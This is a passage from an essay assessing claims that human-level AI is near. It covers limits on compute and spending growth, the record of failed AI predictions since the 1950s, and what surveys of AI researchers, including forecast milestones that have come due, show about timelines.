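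Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, made a similar argument in 2025 and expected the slowdown between 2028 and 2032. He argued that to avoid it, models must earn enough to pay for the next, more expensive round of training, and must start contributing to research before companies run out of people to hire. He put the odds of transformative AI by about 2030 at roughly even, but said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

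An invented example makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next six tenfold increases in training compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the chance of reaching the threshold in any one year is:

log₁₀(g) / 6

If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the recent trend, each year adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of reaching the threshold. At 1.3-fold growth, each year adds about 2. The lower rate is roughly what a company would get from a fixed budget if chips became 30% better value every year. Four fast years from 2027 to 2030 would account for 44% of the probability, and the other 56% would be spread over the next thirty years. So even in this example, the fast years would more likely than not end before the threshold is reached.

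### Power, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow in 2030. Here are the results as multiples of the computing power that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023:

| Limit | Largest run, relative to GPT-4 | Basis of the estimate |
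|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000–100,000 times | 2–45 gigawatts, spread over several American sites |
| Chips | 5,000–300,000 times | The equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100 chips |
| Data | 3,000–10 million times | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video |
| Latency | 150,000–5 million times | The minimum time each training step takes, however many chips share the work |

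Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's was probably feasible by 2030, an increase about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would limit growth first, followed by chips. But Epoch AI studied whether growth could last until 2030, and gave no physical reason why it must stop then.

Growth has mostly stayed on course since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. However, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, and training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely.

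Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months by around 2027, the length beyond which a run stops making economic sense.

The leading companies have also taken a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry, and fourfold growth would require global spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year. He thinks this growth cannot last "unless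 the world fundamentally changes soon", though he sees no reason to expect a sudden halt in 2029.

The shortages have been in particular components. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor dies. The industry could therefore make many more AI chips without first building new processor factories, if it expanded packaging and memory production.

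New factories and power plants take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying chips takes about six months, but building a new chip factory takes four or five years. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster expected on trend around 2030 would be delayed until about 2035.

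That may be too pessimistic. The same analysis forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, whereas Epoch AI now expect it to have more than twice the computing power of today's largest site by January 2028. Big sites open in phases, so the two dates may not refer to the same stage. Delays do happen, though. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

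Data is the hardest limit to assess. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out at about the same time as the money. Training on problems with checkable answers has made companies less dependent on text, but nobody knows how far that method can be extended.

### Money

The stronger reason to expect a slowdown is the cost. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent just over $400 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects in 2025, according to Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex*. By October 2026 they planned to spend $720–740 billion this year. Going from $410 billion to $740 billion means 1.8-fold growth, and here is what happens if it continues:

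| Year | Spending by the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $740 billion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.4 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.9 trillion |

Nearly $8 trillion is about a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. Four companies could spend that much only if AI were already bringing in trillions of dollars, or if investors were certain that it soon would.

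The four companies are already running short of their own cash. Fitzgerald calculates that they had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past twelve months, compared with $209 billion a year earlier. They and other large American technology companies borrowed more than $400 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough*.

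Lenders have so far been willing to finance growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors lent $24 billion of it at 5.75% with a guarantee from the chipmaker Broadcom, and $4.5 billion at 8.5% without one. This is good evidence that a lack of money will not limit growth in computing power in the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about 2030, because $50 billion is less than 1% of the last figure in the table.

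The first estimates for 2027 fall short of the trend. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely, which would be growth of about 35%. Mint, which counts more companies, expects spending to double in 2026 and then rise by 56%. But early estimates have been too low before. In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, roughly $100 billion less than they plan to spend now. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* also reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects demand to exceed his company's capacity throughout 2027. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that investors are less comfortable.

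### How much depends on the assumptions

In the invented example, the figure of 11 points a year comes almost entirely from the choice of six tenfold increases. With twelve, it would be about 5. But a year of 4.5-fold growth covers nearly six times as much of the range as a year of 1.3-fold growth, however wide the range is.

That comparison still assumes that the probability is spread evenly. Suppose instead that the threshold is certain to be at least three tenfold increases in computing power away. Four years of 4.5-fold annual growth amount to only 2.6 tenfold increases, so the fast period would end just before reaching it, and all the probability would fall in the slow decades. People who think that AGI needs a new idea that more computing power will not produce should give the fast years much less weight. They might still give them some, since new ideas are more likely to be found when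 there are many more researchers and experiments.

The slowdown would also be gradual. If spending on chips froze today and chips kept becoming 30% better value each year, the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. (This assumes that purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and that nobody scraps old chips.)

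Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for the argument. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms make the same computing power about three times as effective each year. If that continued after hardware growth slowed, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold in a fast year and 3.9-fold in a slow one. A fast year would then bring only about twice as many doublings as a slow one, instead of nearly six times as many, and the case for a decisive few years would be much weaker.

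Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers would run fewer experiments than they otherwise would, but how much it would slow is as unsettled here as it is for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. There are signs that progress does not always need much more hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an attempt to improve models mainly by making them bigger, disappointed many people in early 2025, while new methods of training models to reason were producing large gains. METR also found that Anthropic's recent speed-up did not come from more computing power.

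If growth slows before AI reaches the threshold, that should count against the claim that AI was in its final phase. In the invented example, if AI had not reached the threshold by the start of 2030, it would have a 16% chance of doing so that year. If it had still not reached the threshold a year later, with growth down to 1.3-fold, the chance for the coming year would be about 3%. Someone who uses this argument to predict AGI by 2030 therefore cannot fairly move the date to 2035 if the prediction fails.

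A slowdown would count more or less strongly against the claim depending on its cause. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists regulation, investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. Legal speed limits of the kind Amodei proposes would delay the threshold but would provide little evidence of how far away it was. If investors pulled out because customers would not pay for what the models could do, that would be evidence that the models were further from doing most human work than their makers believed.

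## The record of earlier claims that human-level AI was near

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the late 1950s, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong. The record contains less evidence than people often assume, and its most famous quotation may be invented, but many people consider it a sufficient answer to the claims of 2026.

### Simon, Minsky and Vinge

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much the two men expected to change within about ten years. Among other things, they forecast that a computer would be the world chess champion by then. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about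 thirty years later than they had forecast.

Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The prediction failed either way, because machines could not do most human work in 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the hype in it, because Simon also expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This only partly defends Simon, because people could have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do all of them, and he still predicted that machines would be able to.

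The most famous quotation is from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article in which Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. No such machine existed by 1978, the end of that range. Other researchers Darrach asked about the timetable often told him "give us 15 years", and if he quoted them accurately, they were wrong too.

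Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The article is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but his own writing was also optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

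I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine sixteen years later, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the most careful of the early predictions. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023 without superhuman AI, although it is arguable whether the "technological means" to create it existed by then. The 2030 date has not yet passed.

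Even in the early years, many researchers did not share this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. A search for published predictions turned up only three from 1971 to 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that expectations were too high.

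### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to study the record systematically. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. When a prediction was only about partial AI or superintelligence, he used its date without adjusting it.

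The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found this range in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence for the joke that AI is always twenty years in the future. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions put AI's arrival within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

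Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were distributed much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. This is fairly weak evidence, because only predictions dated before 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes most predictions with long horizons.

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion was that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public data did not record who was an expert, but one column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each had predictions in both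 the supposed expert group and the supposed non-expert group.

Armstrong then redid the comparison with people sorted by what they worked on:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though he described the data as incredibly sparse. People who work on AGI expect it soonest. This could be because they know most about it or because people who expect it soon choose to work on it.

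AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. The time between when a prediction was made and the date it predicted hardly changed over the years (the correlation was 0.13). However, six predictions from before 1980 all gave times shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 64. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that a larger early survey was not unusually optimistic, which suggests that the early optimism partly reflected who chose to publish.

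These predictions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### Hinton, Musk and Amodei

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it "might be 10 years". The economist Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and one has held up much better than the other.

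Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Reading scans is only part of the job, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand for scans also grew, partly because AI made them faster and cheaper. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of 600 workers in the San Francisco area, but this is less relevant than the headline suggests because those workers are the technologists who perform the scans.

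The prediction did better in a September 2026 *Science* study of DAMO RADAR, an Alibaba model that looks for 146 conditions in abdominal CT scans. The study compared the model with 11 senior and 15 junior radiologists on scans from 300 patients, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). On average, the model outperformed 23 of them, and three senior radiologists did slightly better. The test used only images, whereas doctors normally also know the patient's history and laboratory results. Qazinform's *Alibaba's AI detects cancer from CT scans* reports that the developers intend the model for research only, until further studies show that it is ready for clinical use.

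Hinton's five-year estimate was too short, but his ten-year estimate was about right for at least one important kind of scan. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* similarly concludes that he was right about the technology but wrong about the labour market. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

In April 2024 Elon Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. It had not arrived by the end of 2025 or by April 2026. Brockman's "AGI era" does not make the forecast correct, because it came later and Musk had set a much higher standard.

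In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and essentially all of it within twelve. In February 2026 he told Patel that AI was already writing 90% of code at Anthropic and some other places. Anthropic reported in a securities filing of October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a year after the first deadline. The filing's figure does not show when the share first passed 90%.

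Amodei had not limited his forecast to Anthropic, though, and it was almost certainly wrong about all the code in the world. It was also a weaker claim than it sounded, because an engineer can still have a job without writing any code, by deciding what to build, describing it to an AI and checking the result. Even so, he was at most about a year early for his own company, a much smaller error than Simon's thirty years on chess.

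Recent forecasts have also erred in both directions. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, notes that Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when actual investment was heading for $650–700 billion. Someone quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* expected openly available models to match OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025, but one did so in the fourth. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little.

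### Whether earlier failures count against new claims

The argument that such claims have always been wrong relies on a base rate, which is how often claims of the same kind have come true. But someone has to decide which claims are of the same kind, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts for the following year, makes a useful contrast:

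| Reference class | Claims settled | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Dates for human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's database, as of 2012 | 15 | 0 |
| Forecasts in the State of AI Report, 2018–2024 | 59 | 31, plus 8 partly |
| Forecasts in the State of AI Report, 2025 | 10 | 2, plus 5 partly |

Amodei's hunch that a "country of geniuses" is one to three years away could go in either class. It is a claim about human-level AI, as Simon's was, but unlike Simon's it is also a short-range forecast by someone who can see what his company's next models can do.

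Even with the class settled, it matters what counts as one attempt. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is that if something has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance that it happens next time is:

1 / (n + 2)

Counting the 15 failed predictions gives an estimate of 6%. If we instead count the roughly 70 years since the field was founded in 1956, the chance of human-level AI in the coming year is 1.4%. If we count only the four years since ChatGPT was released, it is 17%. Counting predictions is the worst of these methods, because if ten more people had copied Simon's forecast, the estimate would fall from 6% to under 4% even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

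A deeper problem with the argument is that every claim that comes due before human-level AI first arrives has to fail. Suppose it arrives on 1 January 2040, and that every January since 1960 somebody has predicted it would arrive within twenty years. On the last day of 2039, the predictions from 1960 to 2019 have all failed. The twenty made since then are about to come true, but they are not yet in the record. People would therefore see an unbroken record of failure whether human-level AI was a day away or a century away.

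The failures show that an expert's confident prediction is weak evidence by itself. A new claim is evidence that human-level AI is near only to the extent that people make such claims more often when it is near than when it is far away. If they make them equally often, we should ignore the claims and look at other evidence, which might still point to an early date.

Predictions were common from 1956 to 1973 but then nearly stopped, because methods that worked on simplified problems failed on larger ones. A 1982 article in *Fortune* described the mistake as the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success with a simple system was the first step towards an intelligent one. Many early researchers, for instance, had believed that a machine that mastered chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Counting the failed predictions since 1957 cannot settle the useful question of whether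 the claims of 2026 repeat this mistake, by treating good test results as a step towards abilities that the tests do not measure.

A list of failed predictions about AI should also include predictions that AI could not do something. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have. Computers now translate routinely. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much better case in 1965, and Muehlhauser considers his criticism of the methods of the time largely correct. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods, and some of those statements, read literally, have proved false. *2025 in AI predictions* describes a forecaster who bet against language models on a puzzle that asks for a 20-word sequence with a certain pattern of repeated words, and who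 later marked himself wrong for underestimating reasoning models.

Matthews, a former journalist, describes an error of judgement rather than a failed forecast with a date. In 2015 he thought concern about advanced AI was distracting people from global poverty. He reasoned that if AI was going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks those groups were worse at prediction than he had assumed, and he gives more weight to the people who took AI seriously then. This correction is reasonable, but those people disagreed about dates, so trusting them more does not settle which date to believe.

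Sceptical claims are harder to count because few of them have a deadline. The exception is the claim that human-level AI will not arrive this year, which has been right every year so far. Anyone who repeats it annually will be right until the year human-level AI arrives, which is the only year in which the claim matters. This record should not count as additional evidence, because it reflects the same fact as the failure of every optimistic prediction whose deadline has passed, namely that human-level AI has not yet arrived.

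### Incentives in both directions

AI Impacts found some evidence that public statements are biased towards early dates. It compared people who had chosen to make public predictions with similar people who had answered surveys relatively anonymously. About half of the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was roughly a decade. The median predicted date was 2062 among AI researchers questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012, compared with 2051 in AI researchers' public statements. The groups were small and only roughly matched. The gap could also arise without dishonesty, since people with surprising views are more likely to publish them.

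People have many reasons to exaggerate how near human-level AI is. Investors pay for growth, talented researchers want to work on something historic, and journalists quote bold predictions more often than cautious ones. People who worry about the dangers may also prefer warning too early to warning too late. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the suggestion that 15 to 25 years is a convenient distance for a prediction, because it is near enough for the predictor's work to seem relevant but far enough away that their career will be largely over before anyone can check.

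Pressure to predict late dates is less obvious, but it has existed for decades. After the failures of the 1960s, older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of "crackpottery", and people in that position have good reason to sound cautious. By the early 1980s Minsky was quoting a colleague's estimate that a truly intelligent machine could take "four to 400 years", a range so wide that no reader would live long enough to see it proved wrong. Professionals whose work AI might replace have an interest in believing that it will not, as do companies that sell AI to them as an assistant. An AI company that expects strict regulation might also play down how close it is to dangerous capabilities.

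These pressures do not cancel out neatly, and nobody knows their net effect on the claims made in 2026. It would be a mistake to add the ten-year difference that AI Impacts found to Amodei's forecast of one to three years, because that difference comes from predictions that typically looked about thirty years ahead. His forecast runs out by February 2029, so he lacks the protection that a distant deadline usually gives a forecaster. He may well still be running the company then, and raising money from people who remember what he predicted.

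## Surveys of AI researchers

People who make public predictions about AI tend to give earlier dates than people who answer questionnaires, so it is worth surveying the thousands of researchers who have not made public predictions. The largest regular survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run four times since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, the median year given for HLMI was 2042.

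That is much later than many company leaders expect. But the respondents answered in December 2024, and a very similar question in the same survey produced a date 56 years later. Since then, AI has solved mathematical problems that researchers did not expect it to solve until about 2050.

### Who takes part

AI Impacts invites every author it can find contact details for at leading publication venues. The first two rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and rounds since 2023 have covered six venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts also sends reminders and pays respondents, typically $50 each.

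For the newest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents in the title of its September 2026 announcement, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Here are the results of all four rounds:

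| Round | Respondents | Median year for HLMI | Years ahead | Median year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round.)

Researchers' predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If human-level AI were always twenty years away, as the old joke has it, the date would have moved later instead. Respondents evidently had not expected models that good so soon. Their estimates were probably not very firm to begin with, since one generation of models changed them so much.

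A response rate of 10% is about normal for a survey sent to 20,000 people. The rate matters less than whether the people who reply have different expectations from those who don't. In 2023, when 15% replied, AI Impacts looked up details of many who had not. Women had replied at about two-thirds of the average rate. People who took their first degree in Asia had replied at 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than others, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners are unlikely to dominate the results. These checks are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers, but they cannot detect differences of opinion between people in the same demographic group who replied and those who didn't.

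A more serious weakness is that the survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects, so few respondents can have spent more than a minute or two on the date of HLMI. Machine learning research also does not give people practice at long-range forecasting. Grace herself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

Respondents are also asked to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, so their dates don't account for wars or, arguably, a legally enforced slowdown. Amodei's 90% estimate for the next ten years already accounts for the risk of war, so the gap between him and the average researcher is slightly wider than it looks.

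### How three numbers become a date

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of two versions of its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some give the years by which they think the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the chance that it will exist within a set number of years, such as ten or twenty. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability against time rather than a single year.

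AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and can have a long tail into the future. Call the curve for the first respondent F₁(t), where t is the number of years from now, and so on up to the last respondent, N. The combined forecast is the average of the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published median year is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, which usually differs from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose five researchers expect a 50% chance of HLMI within 10, 15, 40, 50 and 60 years, and each thinks the chance is the same in every year until HLMI arrives. The middle researcher's answer is 40 years, but the average of the five curves reaches 50% after about 27. By then, the two researchers with the earliest dates put the chance that HLMI has arrived at about 85% and 71%, while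 the other three put it between 27% and 37%. With a different spread of opinion, averaging could produce a later date than the middle respondent's.

Averaging also makes small probabilities ambiguous. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that respondents in the 2023 round gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The same average could result if every respondent thought it had a 10% chance, or if a tenth were sure of it and the rest ruled it out.

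The wording of the question also affects the answers. In the 2016 round, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI typically said in 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%. If researchers had a settled view, the second group would have said 50%. Respondents were assigned to the two wordings at random, so the wording must account for most of the gap. AI Impacts keeps both versions and combines the results, which makes rounds comparable but does not show which version is closer to what researchers believe.

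### Every task or every occupation

The 2024 round of the survey put full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation, in 2098, which is 56 years after its date for HLMI. The gap was even larger in earlier rounds. This is strange because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI.

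AI Impacts asks some participants about HLMI and others about full automation, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't require any individual to have contradicted themselves. But it assigns participants at random, so the two groups should hold nearly the same opinions on average. Both questions also ask when automation will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, so delays in deployment should not explain the gap either, unless respondents ignored the instruction.

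AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. One plausible reason is that people given the occupations version start by estimating dates for several particular jobs, including AI researcher and a job they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have a hard case in mind when they reach the final question. People asked about "every task" may instead think of a typical task, although the date depends on the last and hardest one. If so, 2042 is too early, at least as an estimate of what the question literally asks. Thinking about surgeons and shop assistants may also bring to mind customers, regulators and physical machinery, and make people forget that the question is about feasibility, which would make 2098 too late.

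Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, treats the two questions as versions of the same question. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* he recommends giving two points on the combined curve instead of a median. In his summary, surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. This 55-year range describes the researchers' answers much better than the single year 2047 does.

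Adamczewski's figures also show how much the forecast depends on the analysis. The method AI Impacts used in 2023 gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. Averaging those two curves equally would give at least 30% by 2048, but Adamczewski gets 20%. He started from the same answers, so the difference must come from how he combined them.

Neither question measures exactly what a final-phase claim predicts. Someone who thinks AI will take over AI research by 2028 is making a claim about one occupation, and can consistently expect people to remain better than machines at plumbing until 2060. So a researcher who answers 2042 may not disagree with the claim.

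### Milestones that have come due

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular things, and some of those dates have passed or can already be checked. This is the nearest thing to a track record that AI researchers have as a group. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Milestone | Round | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | about 2020 | An AI beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
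| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | about 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About on time |
| Write a high-school essay that would get high marks | 2016 | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | about 2050 | AI did this in 2025 |
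| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | by 2028 | Coding agents could do this by 2026 |
| Solve a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | about 2050 | OpenAI's model did this in September 2026 |

Most of these forecasts were fairly good, except in mathematics. An error of two or three years is respectable for a ten-year forecast, and researchers were wrong in both directions. They expected AI to do laundry sooner than it did and to write essays later than it did.

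According to VentureBeat, researchers thought in October 2023 that it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematics problems for which an institute announced prizes of $1 million each in 2000. The researchers expected AI to produce theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22 years. Less than three years after these forecasts, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

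Researchers had misjudged the pace of the whole field. OpenAI released more than 700 papers in October, covering hundreds of problems and including advances related to three of the five Millennium problems then remaining, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If AI had solved only one isolated problem that turned out to be easier than it looked, chance could have explained the early success. A forecast of 27 years leaves about a 7% chance of success in the first three years if the chance is the same every year, so a survey with dozens of milestones should produce a few such surprises.

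Forecasters and expert panelists made the same mistake as people answering a questionnaire in fifteen minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 2035. In a 2025 expert panel that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the members put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at only about 30%.

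How much this should change the forecast date for HLMI depends on how similar mathematics is to other work. Mathematics is unusually easy to train for, because a computer can check each attempted proof. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models which can solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. HLMI requires machines to be better than people at every task, so its date depends on the tasks they master last. An error in forecasting one of the first is weak evidence about that date, and the laundry forecast may be a better guide to it.

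Claims about AI research are different. Computers can measure the results of much of this research, such as whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing power. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to anything that can be tested, including improving AI's ability to build AI. If he is even partly right, researchers' forecasts are probably too late for the threshold that most final-phase claims depend on. However, choices about which experiments deserve months of work are much harder to test than a proof.

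### Smaller and newer polls

The AI Impacts survey has no data from 2025 or 2026, so people have turned to other polls. One of the better known is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which published it with a report by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question concerned a method and gave no date, so the result does not show that researchers reject short timelines, though people often cite it as proof that they do. Developers have also changed their methods since then, and it is unclear whether a respondent in early 2025 would have counted today's long training runs on checkable problems as "current approaches".

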